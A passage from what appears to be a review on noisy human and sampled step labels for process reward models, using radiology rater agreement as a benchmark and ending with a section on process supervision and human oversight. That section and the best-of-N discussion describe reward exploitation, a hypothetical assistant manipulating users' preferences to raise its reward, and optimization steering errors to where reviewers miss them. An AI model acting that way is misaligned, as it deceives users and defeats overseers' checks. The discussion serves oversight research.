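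However, both physicians started from the same proposed labels, so their labels matched on every step whenever both accepted them. If both did so for half of the explanations, they would have agreed on only 69% of the remaining steps, which implies an accuracy of 81%. The 92% estimate is therefore probably too high for physicians who start from a blank form.

Agreement on the exact location of an error is much lower. Six annotators in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) judged 18 solutions to just six very hard physics questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% on whether the reasoning contained an error, but only 43% on which step was the first false one. Accuracy can be at most the square root of agreement, so the ceiling for the exact step is about 66%. Later labels may be more consistent, because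 the annotators' discussions led to a clearer rule for exploratory reasoning, their largest source of disagreement.

*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo et al., 2026) found a similar drop for practical instructions. In one example, a model explained how to sell a share of an apartment but left out the 30 days that co-owners have to respond. Three raters judged 200 sets of instructions. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.59 for whether a set contained a critical failure and 0.31 for the location of the first one.

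Facts and inferences need separate figures. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, collected five labels for each step of answers to general questions. Alpha was 0.49 for facts that raters checked against Wikipedia passages and 0.46 for inferences from earlier steps. An alpha of 0.46 would correspond to 84% rater accuracy if labels were balanced, but it corresponds to about 91% here because about one inference in eight was wrong.

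In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two annotators read a set of agents' traces and marked which of 17 kinds of error occurred in each. Their kappa of 0.47 almost equals the middle radiology value, but they agreed on 86.8% of decisions, which implies 93% accuracy. Much of that agreement comes from kinds of error that neither annotator marked. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports 89% to 93% agreement between pairs of its three raters on errors in the steps of puzzle solutions. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, reports over 95% agreement on the positions of errors, but only for traces on which two AI labelers had already agreed completely.

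| Source | What raters judged | Agreement | Implied accuracy of one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyen and colleagues | First error in mechanical tasks | Alpha 0.98 or higher | Over 99% |
| *PHANTOM RECALL* | Errors in puzzle steps | 91% | 95% |
| *GRACE* | Whether a text supports a step | Kappa 0.82 | 95% |
| *AlphaDiana* | Kinds of error in a trace | 87%, kappa 0.47 | 93% |
| *MedPRMBench* | Medical steps | 85%, kappa 0.69 | 92% |
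| Yeadon and colleagues | Whether a physics trace has an error | 86% | 92% |
| Jacovi and colleagues | Inferences | Alpha 0.46 | 84–91% |
| Chang and colleagues | Whether instructions have a critical failure | Alpha 0.59 | 89% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | First false step in physics | 43% | At most 66% |
| Chang and colleagues | First critical failure | Alpha 0.31 | About 55–60% |

These measurements should count for more than the radiology figures because they come from the task itself. Accuracy was 84% or higher except when raters had to locate the first error in difficult material, so the middle and high radiology values fit these measurements better than the low one. But several teams showed suggested labels to raters, chose the best raters or set aside difficult traces. Radiology is still a useful check because many of its studies had experts read ordinary cases with no suggestions.

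### What the transfer from radiology assumes

Using radiology figures for step labels assumes that seeing a feature is like judging an inference. But step raters judge a model's wording, and fluent wording can hide a fault. In early trials, some of Chang and colleagues' raters missed indisputable failures because the instructions read smoothly. Even so, Jacovi and colleagues' raters agreed about as often on inferences as on facts they could check against a passage, so the kind of judgement may matter less than it seems to.

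The estimate also requires a descriptor to be a unit comparable to a step, but step boundaries depend on how the model divides its reasoning. In the physics study, agreement rose from 43% to 64% when neighboring steps counted as a match, so many of the disagreements were about where an error began. Some mistakes are omissions, which aren't in any step. One kind of planted error in *MedPRMBench* is a deleted precaution, such as a check of kidney function before a scan with a contrast agent, and raters have to assign the omission to one of the remaining steps.

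It's less clear whether experts and labelers differ in the same way. Radiologists disagree largely because each has a stable personal threshold, and labelers seem to have them too. In Chang and colleagues' early trials, some raters called any departure from the reference instructions critical, while others let serious failures pass. Alpha was 0.27, close to the low radiology kappa. It rose to 0.59 after the team improved the training and picked three raters with a qualification test, though a change in scoring may account for part of the rise. Radiologists have years of common training, while labelers range from crowd workers to physicists, so radiology is probably a better guide to the pattern of labelers' disagreement than to its size.

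Kappas from radiology apply directly to step labels only if errors are as common among steps as the feature is among scans. Accuracy is safer to carry over. Raters who are 85% accurate have a kappa of 0.48 when half the steps are wrong, but only 0.29 when one in eight is wrong. Jacovi and colleagues' raters reached 0.46 with about one in eight steps wrong, which is higher than the middle radiology value would predict.

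The estimate also assumes that people can judge steps one at a time, although each step depends on earlier ones. Jacovi and colleagues tried to make this possible by telling raters to assume that all stated facts were true when judging an inference. In one example, a model gives Texas a population of 39.53 million and California 39.24 million, then concludes that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the inference counts as correct. The rule doesn't help when an earlier inference is faulty, and the researchers leave the correctness of later inferences undefined. An invalid earlier step was a complication in 29% of the inferences on which raters agreed least.

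*MedPRMBench* tests how well a simple program can detect planted errors from the words of a single step, without the question or the neighboring steps. The program scored 67.6 on a scale where guessing would give about 50 and perfect labels 100. The wording of a step therefore provides some evidence of a planted error, but most of the evidence must come from the context.

These objections matter least for steps that judge evidence, such as whether a passage supports a claim or whether a test result fits a diagnosis. The rater has to choose a threshold, as a radiologist does when deciding between "sharp" and "indistinct". Jacovi and colleagues' raters had to separate full from partial support, and the definitions of such categories complicated the labeling of 24% of the facts on which they agreed least.

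The analogy is weakest for algebra that a rater can check by redoing it, because the rater has no threshold to set. No visual descriptor reaches the near-perfect agreement found on mechanical tasks. But raters can still disagree about numerical steps. Calculations and units were the most common complication among the inferences that divided Jacovi and colleagues' raters, at 42%. Some of their questions asked for rough estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week, which leave room to argue about rounding and assumptions.

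### A chest X-ray benchmark

AI researchers use radiologists' findings on chest X-rays both to test models and to reward their intermediate steps. *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set built for the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Language models extracted findings from existing reports and matched them to 12 labels. Seventeen chest radiologists from four countries then checked these labels against the images, with three radiologists checking each of 1,000 examinations.

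Kappa was 0.48 for airspace opacity, a hazy or white area where something other than air fills the lung. Six of the other eleven findings were above 0.75 (the paper's abstract says most were), and the rest were between 0.63 and 0.75. Airspace opacity was present in 85% of the examinations, which lowers kappa. But prevalence can't be the whole explanation, because hiatal hernia was present in under 2% and had the highest kappa, 0.81. A hernia has a specific appearance, while "airspace opacity" covers collapsed lung, pneumonia and bleeding.

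These kappas are higher than they would be between two radiologists, because Wei and colleagues compared each radiologist with the majority vote of three, which includes that radiologist's own vote. When the three split two to one, one radiologist in three differs from the majority, but two of the three possible pairs disagree, so this method halves the measured disagreement. For the overall verdict on whether all the suggested labels were right, kappa with the majority was 0.62, which corresponds to about 0.25 between two radiologists.

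The adjustment is harder for single findings, because some radiologists who rejected the suggested labels left no usable notes. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), kappa was 0.76 and AC1 was 0.67, although the two should be almost equal for a finding present in 46% of the examinations. The two figures must therefore come from different comparisons, and the lower one is probably closer to agreement between radiologists. Using it would reduce the implied accuracy from 93% to 91%.

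Like the physicians in *MedPRMBench*, radiologists who accepted all the suggestions ended up with identical lists. However, the final benchmark contains only 200 examinations, chosen from the 381 for which at least two radiologists accepted every label. Its labels should be more reliable than the kappas for the full 1,000 suggest, but a model's score on it won't measure how the model handles cases on which experts disagree.

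### Reward models that learn from reports

Thomas, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports*, trained a PRM that treats each sentence of an AI-written report as a step. A program, rather than a radiologist, labeled each sentence by comparing it with the report that a radiologist had originally written for the same X-ray. It labeled the sentence "correct" if any sentence in the radiologist's report implied it, and "hallucinated" otherwise. The researchers acknowledge that a true statement therefore counted as a hallucination if the radiologist had left it out.

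Two sources of error combine in these labels. Suppose that the original radiologist is right about 85% of findings, the middle estimate, and that the matching program is right 80% of the time, as it was on its own test. If the errors are independent, a label is right when both are right or when their mistakes cancel out:

0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.71

The low and high radiology estimates give 66% and 76%. The smaller of the team's two PRMs matched the labels 75% of the time, slightly more often than a perfect reader of the images would under the middle estimate. This is possible because the PRM never sees the image and uses only the clinical context and the sentences so far, from which it can learn what radiologists tend to mention and which sentences the program tends to accept.

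*VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) measured how well reports match images. It compared labels that a radiologist took from the summaries of 500 chest X-ray reports with the majority verdict of five radiologists who saw only the images. Average kappa was between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how the researchers counted uncertain wording. The image readers saw an enlarged heart in 151 cases, but the label from the summary was negative in 101 of them. In intensive care, where patients have repeated X-rays, reports often leave out an enlarged heart unless something has changed. Radiologists who write reports also know the patient's history. One wrote of "decreased pulmonary edema" (fluid in the lungs) where the image readers saw none.

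*Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) found an even weaker match between reports and images in 1,000 examinations, most of them with at least one reported finding. In 24%, the report was normal but reviewers saw an abnormality in the image, and in 20%, the report described an abnormality but reviewers saw none. Together with the published F1 score of 69%, these figures imply a kappa of about zero for whether an X-ray was abnormal.

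In *ChestX-Reasoner*, Fan, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to explain its reading of an X-ray before it answers. They used radiology reports to reward the model directly, without training a separate PRM. The model was rewarded for the share of its stated findings that matched the patient's report, so four matches out of five would earn 0.8. They assumed that anything the report didn't mention was normal. If the radiologist hadn't mentioned an enlarged heart, the model would therefore lose reward for correctly reporting it and gain reward for wrongly calling the heart normal.

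Adding this reward raised the model's average reasoning score from 0.512 to 0.525. In *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model did best on most measures when the reward covered both its reasoning and its final report. But these scores mainly measure how closely a model's output matches radiologists' reports, so we can't tell from them whether the model has become better at reading images or at reproducing what reports usually contain.

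Training on reports by many authors partly averages out their personal thresholds, but not habits most of them share, such as not mentioning an enlarged heart that hasn't changed. Labels from several radiologists who look only at the image would remove this bias, but would cost much more.

### A range for each kind of step

The ranges below are judgements based on the figures above, not confidence intervals. Each is a ceiling for labels from one rater, not for majority labels.

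| Kind of step | Ceiling | Assumption that moves it most |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra, sorting and other steps that a rater can redo | 95–99% | Raters don't share mistakes. If all of them misjudge the same 5% of steps, none can be more than 95% accurate. |
| Whether a given text supports a claim | 85–95% | Raters only have to say yes or no. If they choose among four levels of support, the lower end falls to about 78%. |
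| Expert inference, as in medicine or physics | 81–92% | Raters judge for themselves. The upper end comes partly from physicians who saw suggested labels. |
| Whether practical instructions would fail | 76–89% | Raters have had training in what counts as a failure. The lower end comes from early trials. |
| What an image shows | 76–93% | The feature is present in about half the cases. If it is present in a tenth, the range is 86–97%. |
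| Exact position of the first error in expert or practical reasoning | 55–66% | Only an exact match counts. If a neighboring step also counts, the limit for physics rises to about 80%. |

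## What noisy step labels do to a process reward model

A process reward model can be more accurate than the raters who labeled its training data, but even their random mistakes change its scores. This matters when someone combines the scores of several steps or searches for the solution with the highest score.

### How noise changes the score of a step

Suppose that raters mark correct steps as incorrect at rate *e*₀ and wrong steps as correct at rate *e*₁, whatever the step says. Let *P* be the true probability that a step is correct, given everything the PRM can read. The step gets the label "correct" either because it is correct and the rater accepts it, with probability (1 − *e*₀)*P*, or because it is wrong and the rater misses the error, with probability *e*₁(1 − *P*). The usual training loss is smallest when the score equals the frequency of the label, so a well-fitted PRM learns:

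score = (1 − *e*₀)*P* + *e*₁(1 − *P*) = *e*₁ + (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁)*P*

If *e*₀ is 0.05 and *e*₁ is 0.15, scores run from 0.15 for a step that is certainly wrong to 0.95 for one that is certainly right. The scores rank individual steps in the same order as *P* does, as long as *e*₀ + *e*₁ is less than 1. Anyone who knows both rates can recover *P* by subtracting *e*₁ from the score and dividing by 1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁.

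Label noise also shifts the natural cut-off. A step with even odds of being correct now scores 0.55, so a cut-off of 0.5 will pass some steps that are probably wrong. Lightman and colleagues found that their large PRM was slightly biased towards calling steps correct. When they used it to label data for smaller models, they counted a step as incorrect if the PRM gave it more than a 20% probability of being incorrect.

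With limited data, noise also makes training less efficient. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) analyzes a simplified model in which each label flips with probability η. If the right score for a step is *q*, the average squared gap between *q* and the label is (1 − 4η)*q*(1 − *q*) + η. For a clear step with *q* = 0.99, this is 0.01 with clean labels and 0.058 when 5% of labels flip. Mislabeled steps then cause most of the adjustments that training makes for such steps.

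### Why multiplying scores penalizes length

At these rates, every step of a sound solution scores 0.95, even if the PRM has no uncertainty about whether the steps are correct. Multiplying the step scores therefore penalizes longer solutions, whereas with clean labels a sound solution of any length would score 1. A common alternative is to use the lowest step score. In the table, each doubtful step has a 50% chance of being correct, independent of the others.

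| Solution | Chance that every step is right | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, 10 steps | 100% | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Sound, 20 steps | 100% | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| 3 steps, one doubtful | 50% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 10 steps, five doubtful | 3% | 0.04 | 0.55 |

The product ranks the short doubtful solution above the sound twenty-step one. The minimum ranks that pair correctly but can't distinguish a solution with one doubtful step from one with five. It also has some length bias, because a real PRM's scores fluctuate. If each sound step has a 2% chance of an undeservedly low score, 18% of sound ten-step solutions will contain at least one such score, compared with 33% of twenty-step solutions.

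Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, prove a more general version for product scoring. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so errors from separate steps add up. If these errors have some minimum variance and are not too strongly correlated, the expected squared error of the log score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. An ORM scores the whole solution once, and its error has a bound that doesn't depend on length.

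In practice, the choice of scoring rule has made little difference. Lightman and colleagues' PRM solved 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum when neutral steps counted as correct. When neutral steps counted as incorrect, the figures were 77.4% and 77.8%. The largest gap among these four results is four of the 500 test problems. Lee and colleagues also found only marginal differences between the product, the minimum, the average and the score of the last step. One likely reason is that these tests compare solutions to the same problem, and such solutions tend to have similar lengths.

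### Process and outcome models in best-of-N tests

In a best-of-N test, a reward model picks one of N solutions and a program checks its final answer. The best-known evidence for process reward models (PRMs) is still a 2023 test by Lightman and colleagues, in which their PRM scored 78.2% and their outcome reward model (ORM) scored 72.4%. Taking the most common answer scored 69.6%, and the PRM's lead grew as N increased. On recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM scored 72.9% and the ORM scored 63.8%.

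The two models had different training data, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, using the large PRM in place of human labelers. Training on step labels still gave better results than training on outcome labels. Outcome labels from the large PRM also worked noticeably better than labels from checking the final answer, which mark a solution correct even if it reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. Final-answer labels are therefore noisy too, and that noise accounts for part of the PRM's lead over an ORM trained on them.

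Later comparisons are less favorable to PRMs. Lee and colleagues trained PRMs and ORMs under the same conditions. The PRM did better in mathematics, where people had labeled the steps. Across 14 subjects including law and health, where a language model had labeled the steps, the ordinary PRM and ORM did about equally well. An ORM that writes out its own check before giving a verdict performed best.

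Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to label noise and long traces, but part of it depends on what counts as success. They found that 15.3% of the solutions in ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 in which people marked the first error, contained a wrong step but reached the right answer. PRMs usually learn to treat everything after an error as wrong, so they tend to reject these solutions. That lowers their score when only the answer counts, but it is correct when the reasoning must also be sound.

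### Experiments that add known noise

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of noise by flipping step labels in PRM800K, the human-labeled dataset, at known rates. The ordinary PRM was highly sensitive to the flips when it judged whole solutions. A PRM that writes out its reasoning before each verdict was more robust.

Experiments from 2026 mostly add noise to other kinds of label, and they find that models tolerate it better. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to locate errors using only one label per trace. They replaced up to 20% of the correct traces with flawed ones still labelled "correct". The model's average F1 score on ProcessBench fell from 64.3 to 62.0. Most of that drop came with the first 5% of noise, so some of it may be chance.

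*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and receives rewards. Some reference answers were replaced with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. In most settings, results stayed close to normal with up to 30% of answers corrupted. Some models tolerated 70% on mathematics and science, while others deteriorated at 50%. These results don't necessarily apply to step labels, because a PRM has many chances to make a mistake in a long solution.

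### Noise that depends on the content of a step

*Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) distinguishes noise that is the same for every item, noise that depends on the true label, and noise that varies from item to item. The formula above covers the first two with fixed values of *e*₀ and *e*₁. When the rates vary with the content of a step, the ranking of steps by score can change, as well as the scale of the scores.

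Suppose raters accept fluent but wrong steps 70% of the time and correct but oddly worded steps 60% of the time. A well-fitted PRM will score the wrong steps 0.70 and the correct ones 0.60. More labels from the same raters only make these scores more precise. If the raters had made the same number of mistakes at random across all steps, the correct steps would have scored higher.

The mistakes that PRMs miss seem to follow patterns. In one solution from Lightman and colleagues, the model counts five ways for two people to exchange balls of the same color, but overlooks that one person has two balls to choose from. Their PRM accepted the step, and they report that it occasionally misses counting mistakes of this sort. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports a small check of another PRM, which handled 15 of 20 calculation errors correctly but only 9 of 20 logical errors.

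*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) seems to show the opposite for reward models that learn which of two answers people prefer. Systematic calibration errors in the training labels made almost no difference, while making half the labels random lowered performance on a standard benchmark from slightly above 0.80 to 0.757. But a calibration error that affects all ratings similarly presumably leaves most answers in the same order, and content-dependent noise is harmful when it changes that order.

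### Searching for high scores finds the PRM's errors

Best-of-N selection doesn't draw solutions at random. It picks whichever has the highest score, which may be high because the solution is good or because the PRM is wrong about it. Suppose that 10% of a model's solutions to a hard problem are sound, 1% are flawed in a way that the PRM scores above any sound solution, and the PRM scores the rest low. Selection succeeds if the sample contains at least one sound solution and no deceptive one, which has probability 0.99^N − 0.89^N:

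| Solutions sampled | Chance that a deceptive one is present | Chance of picking a sound one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 59% |
| 20 | 18% | 72% |
| 100 | 63% | 37% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

More samples help at first, then make the result worse. Lightman and colleagues saw a mild version of this with their ORM, whose accuracy on the easiest fifth of problems fell slightly as the number of samples grew. Their PRM's accuracy on those problems did not fall, perhaps partly because they focused on labeling wrong solutions that the PRM rated highly. In their experiments with smaller models, labeling mostly such solutions was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labeling solutions chosen at random.

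Random errors in selecting a solution do less damage. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025), ignoring the PRM half the time and picking a solution at random instead lowered accuracy only from 76.3% to 72.5%. These figures imply that a random pick was right about 69% of the time, so the PRM was adding fewer than eight points and the noise removed half of them. The paper describes the result as keeping 95% of the clean score, which includes the accuracy that random picks would have achieved without the PRM.

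Training a model against the score is a stronger form of search, because the model can learn to produce more of whatever scores well. A common method raises the score while penalizing departures from the original model. The optimal model under this method multiplies each solution's original probability by exp(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a solution that scores 0.90 becomes about 20 times more likely relative to one that scores 0.60. When *e*₀ is 0.05, a sound two-step solution and a sound ten-step solution have these product scores, so even random noise could train a model to cut steps. The same reweighting can make deceptive solutions common even if they were rare at first.

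Training against a noisy PRM can still help. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) reports that this training raised one model's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on competition problems. These scores count only final answers, so they don't show whether the reasoning improved. Ding and colleagues list reward exploitation as a remaining weakness of PRMs but don't measure it.

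### Labels made by sampling continuations

*Math-Shepherd* took its step labels from sampling instead of from people. A model restarts from each step, and in a common version of this method, the step counts as correct if any of eight continuations reaches the right answer.

The errors in these labels differ from those in human ones. If a step is wrong but the model corrects the mistake in 20% of continuations, there is an 83% chance that at least one of eight will succeed and the step will be labeled correct. If a step is correct but the problem is so hard that only 5% of continuations succeed, there is a 66% chance that all eight will fail and the step will be labeled wrong. More sampling doesn't fix both errors, because with 64 continuations both steps would nearly always be labeled correct.

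Errors in sampled labels depend on how well the model's ability matches the problem, whereas human errors depend on what a rater overlooks or counts as a mistake. Ding and colleagues compared sampled labels with human ones and found that a model tended to place the first error too early on problems it rarely solved. A strong model placed it too late on problems it usually solved, because it could repair the mistake. For two models, 52% and 56% of the sampled labels were wrong.

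*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of a PRM trained on noisy sampled labels scoring steps wrongly. In one trace, the PRM gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treated 481 as prime, although 481 is 13 × 37. In another, it gave only 40.3 to a correct conversion of a number from base 3.

High values of *e*₁ also move the cut-off a long way. If sampling labels 60% of wrong steps and 95% of correct ones as correct, a PRM trained on those labels will give a step that is certainly wrong a score of 0.60, and a cut-off of 0.5 will catch nothing. One PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data comes close to this pattern on ProcessBench's competition problems, where it accepted 97% of the correct solutions but located only 19% of the errors. A higher cut-off might have caught some of the errors it missed.

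### Repeated labels, votes and adjudication

There is little direct evidence on whether it is better to collect second opinions on steps that humans have already labeled or to have them label new steps, but arithmetic gives some guidance. The table assumes that each rater is right 85% of the time and that raters' errors are independent.

| Procedure | Labels per step | Steps kept | Accuracy of labels |
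|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 1 | 100% | 85% |
| Majority of three | 3 | 100% | 94% |
| Two raters, and a third if they disagree | 2.26 | 100% | 94% |
| Two raters, and an infallible judge if they disagree | 2.26 | 100% | 98% |
| Two raters, keeping only agreements | 2 | 74.5% | 97% |

For training, labeling new steps is usually better than collecting more labels for the same steps. The value of a label for telling good steps from bad ones grows roughly with the square of *J*, the probability that a rater marks a wrong step as incorrect minus the probability that they mark a correct step as incorrect. *J* is 0.70 for one of these raters and 0.88 for a majority of three, so a majority label is worth about 1.6 single labels but costs as much as three. Additional labels for the same step are more useful in a test set, where mistakes don't average out, or when good problems are scarce.

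Adjudication, in which a third person settles disagreements between two raters, gives the same accuracy as three votes with a quarter less work. It can't correct a mistake that both raters made, because the adjudicator sees only the steps they disagree on.

A team that already has several votes per step can also use the share of raters who accepted the step as a soft label. If two of three raters accept a step, the label is 2/3 instead of 1. The training loss is then exactly the average of the losses for the three separate votes, so no information is lost. But the PRM learns the share of raters who would accept a step, which is 0.85 for a sound one. With majority labels, it would learn 0.94. Multiplied over ten sound steps, these scores give 0.20 and 0.53. Soft labels therefore suit a team that ranks single steps or can correct the scale, while majority labels are safer when step scores are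 multiplied to score a whole solution.

Most tests of soft labels have used labels from models. Ding and colleagues got the best results when they softened only the labels on the two steps before the apparent error, rather than all of the labels or none. *DC-W2S* (2026), a paper on biological reasoning, instead estimates how reliable each label is from how much several AI labelers agree.

### Filtering and correcting sampled labels

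Another remedy is to keep only the solutions on which two labelling methods agree. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) kept those where sampled labels and a language model's judgement put the error in the same place, about 40% of 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on these solutions located errors much better than one trained on all the sampled labels, and about as well as one trained on all the language model's labels. The three PRMs performed almost equally in best-of-N tests.

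This kind of filter works best if the methods make different mistakes. In *SPARE*, Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych had a language model label steps by comparing them with a reference solution, and their manual analysis suggests that its errors complement those of sampling. But Lee and colleagues found that filtering removed many long traces outside mathematics, and the PRM that depended on the filter did worst in the subjects where trace lengths had shifted most. A looser filter kept more traces but didn't improve the results.

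Ding and colleagues try to correct sampled labels instead. They estimate how often the model solves each problem and use only the problems it solves fairly often. They also divide each step's success rate by the success rate for the whole problem, so that a hard problem doesn't make its steps look wrong. On ProcessBench, this cut the share of wrong labels from 52% to 29% for one model and from 56% to 19% for another.

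Xie and colleagues use a language model to check whether a successful continuation explicitly corrected the step, and count the continuation as a failure if it did. They then train a PRM, replace any label that differs too much from the PRM's score, and repeat with stricter limits. The first stage raised agreement with human labels only from 61–67% to 67–71%, but it had a much larger effect on the trained PRM. In the following table, the F1 score combines the share of errors that a PRM locates exactly with the share of correct solutions that it accepts. The best-of-eight figures come from different problems in the two studies.

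| Study | Training labels | F1 on ProcessBench | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Sampled (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 28.9 | 68.3% |
| Ding and colleagues | Human (PRM800K) | 56.5 | 69.3% |
| Ding and colleagues | Sampled and corrected | 59.1 | 70.1% |
| Ding and colleagues | Most common answer, no PRM | – | 68.7% |
| Xie and colleagues | Sampled | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| Xie and colleagues | After the language model's check | 44.3 | 74.7% |
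| Xie and colleagues | After relabeling by the PRM as well | 57.4 | 75.9% |
| Xie and colleagues | Most common answer, no PRM | – | 75.8% |

Correction roughly doubles the F1 scores but adds only two to four points to best-of-eight accuracy. This would make sense if much of the noise distorts the scale of the scores more than their order, because locating an error requires a cut-off, while choosing a solution requires only a ranking. Even after correction, Xie and colleagues' PRM does no better than taking the most common answer. Without correction, the PRM's choices are less accurate than the model's single default answer, which is right 72.7% of the time.

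The lead of corrected labels over human ones also comes with a trade-off. On olympiad problems, Ding and colleagues' best PRM located 44% of errors, compared with 36% for the PRM trained on human labels, but it accepted only 48% of correct solutions, compared with 87%.

Jia and colleagues got much smaller gains when they applied Ding and colleagues' method to the existing *Math-Shepherd* data. F1 rose from 27.8 to 29.1 with one base model and from 21.8 to 25.9 with another. Ding and colleagues had generated new solutions and selected suitable problems, so much of their improvement may come from better data rather than from repairing labels.

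Factors other than label noise also limit a PRM. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which applies sampled labels to software testing, people checked 450 step labels and changed 10% of them. The PRM matched the corrected labels 77% of the time, so its error rate was 23%, more than twice that of the sampling method.

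## What rater disagreement means for human oversight of AI

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Stuhlmüller and Byun, gives two reasons to supervise a model's steps besides getting more right answers. First, many important tasks have no result that anyone can check in time. People can't wait 30 years to grade a forecast, but they can examine the reasoning behind it. Similarly, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it. Second, when a capable system is trained on a measured result, corrupting the measurement may be easier than doing the task well.

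Uesato and colleagues illustrate such tampering with a hypothetical assistant. If its training rewards users' total satisfaction, it may nudge them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action separately, a later change in users' preferences adds nothing to the reward for the earlier action. The assistant could still influence users, but training would no longer reward it for doing so. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* notes that this idea is also called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

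People have to understand a step to approve it, so training that rewards approved steps also favors reasoning that people can follow. Uesato and colleagues caution that a written trace may not reflect the computation that produced the answer, and that a rater may label a step by the result it led to. Showing raters the final answer can therefore weaken the protection against tampering.

### The case for outcomes

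Outcomes are easy to check when a program can do it, and nobody has to understand how the model reached them. Chip designers can measure the power and area a layout needs, whereas judging each design decision would take detailed expertise. Ought concedes that training a whole system on one metric nearly always improves that metric, and that systems trained this way overtook more structured ones in computer vision and language.

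Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome labels where a reliable and complete measure exists, and step labels elsewhere. In mathematics the choice matters less than usual, because a wrong step tends to make the final answer wrong. Their outcome-supervised reward model was trained only on final-answer labels, yet its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time and final-answer labels only 77%. They expect a weaker link between steps and outcomes in other fields, where manipulation, for example, may improve the measured result. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* also leaves open how far the advantage of step labels extends beyond mathematics.

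Rater disagreement strengthens the case for judging final answers instead of reasoning steps only when a machine can check the answers. If people must judge both the steps of a literature review and its conclusion, the radiology studies give no general reason to expect better agreement on the conclusion. Disagreement also weakens the claim that people can follow a model's reasoning. When two qualified raters disagree about a step, the step may be ambiguous, or at least one of them may have misunderstood it. By recording these disagreements, a team can learn where human understanding is weakest, which it can't learn from checking final answers.

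### Noisy labels for the right thing

Noisy step labels don't necessarily mean that process supervision fails. Suppose that 1,000 traces all reach the right answer but 200 contain a faulty step, which is about the rate the average rater found in Uesato and colleagues' study for the model trained on final answers. Two raters each catch 80% of the flawed traces and wrongly reject 10% of the sound ones. If their mistakes were independent, their kappa would be only 0.43, even though each catches most of the flawed traces.

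| Check | Sound traces kept | Flawed traces kept | Kept traces that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| One rater as well | 720 | 40 | 95% |
| A majority of three raters as well | 778 | 21 | 97% |

The final-answer check makes no mistakes here, but it checks only the answer, so it is not enough when the reasoning has to be sound. If only the answer matters, the raters add nothing and discard solutions with correct answers.

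Pooling raters' judgments helps less when the raters make the same errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 people judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, with about five or six ratings per sentence. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 80.6%. If the raters' errors had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. Raters must therefore have tended to misjudge the same sentences, although some of the reference labels, which also came from people, may have been wrong.

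*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, considers how to handle errors that human raters share. If people are systematically wrong about a question, an oversight method has to reach its conclusion through other questions. The post proposes a debate in which the side attacking a claim may overrule human answers to a small share of questions. The claim is then accepted only if some argument for it works without relying on those answers.

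People's error rate depends on the questions they get. Suppose they answer 98% of ordinary questions correctly. If training leads the debaters to draw half their questions from the 2% that people get wrong, people will be wrong half the time. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a similar risk for AI systems that do safety research, where optimization concentrates their mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Even high rater agreement on ordinary traces can't rule out these risks.

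### Dividing a task into parts

Ought divides long tasks into short ones that make sense by themselves. For example, to find out whether iron supplements are harmful, a system could search for papers and then ask whether each one addresses the question, whether it reports a randomized trial and whether its risk of bias is acceptable. People should agree more easily about randomization than about the whole review. But they must still decide for themselves how much risk of bias is acceptable, and in the study of ankle fractures, splitting a judgment into smaller decisions made no real difference to agreement.

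There is also little evidence that division improves accuracy. In one of Jain and colleagues' experiments, raters saw a sentence broken into separate factual claims, with evidence and a model's explanation for each. They were not significantly more accurate than raters without help. The explanations could have misled the raters who saw them, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of division.

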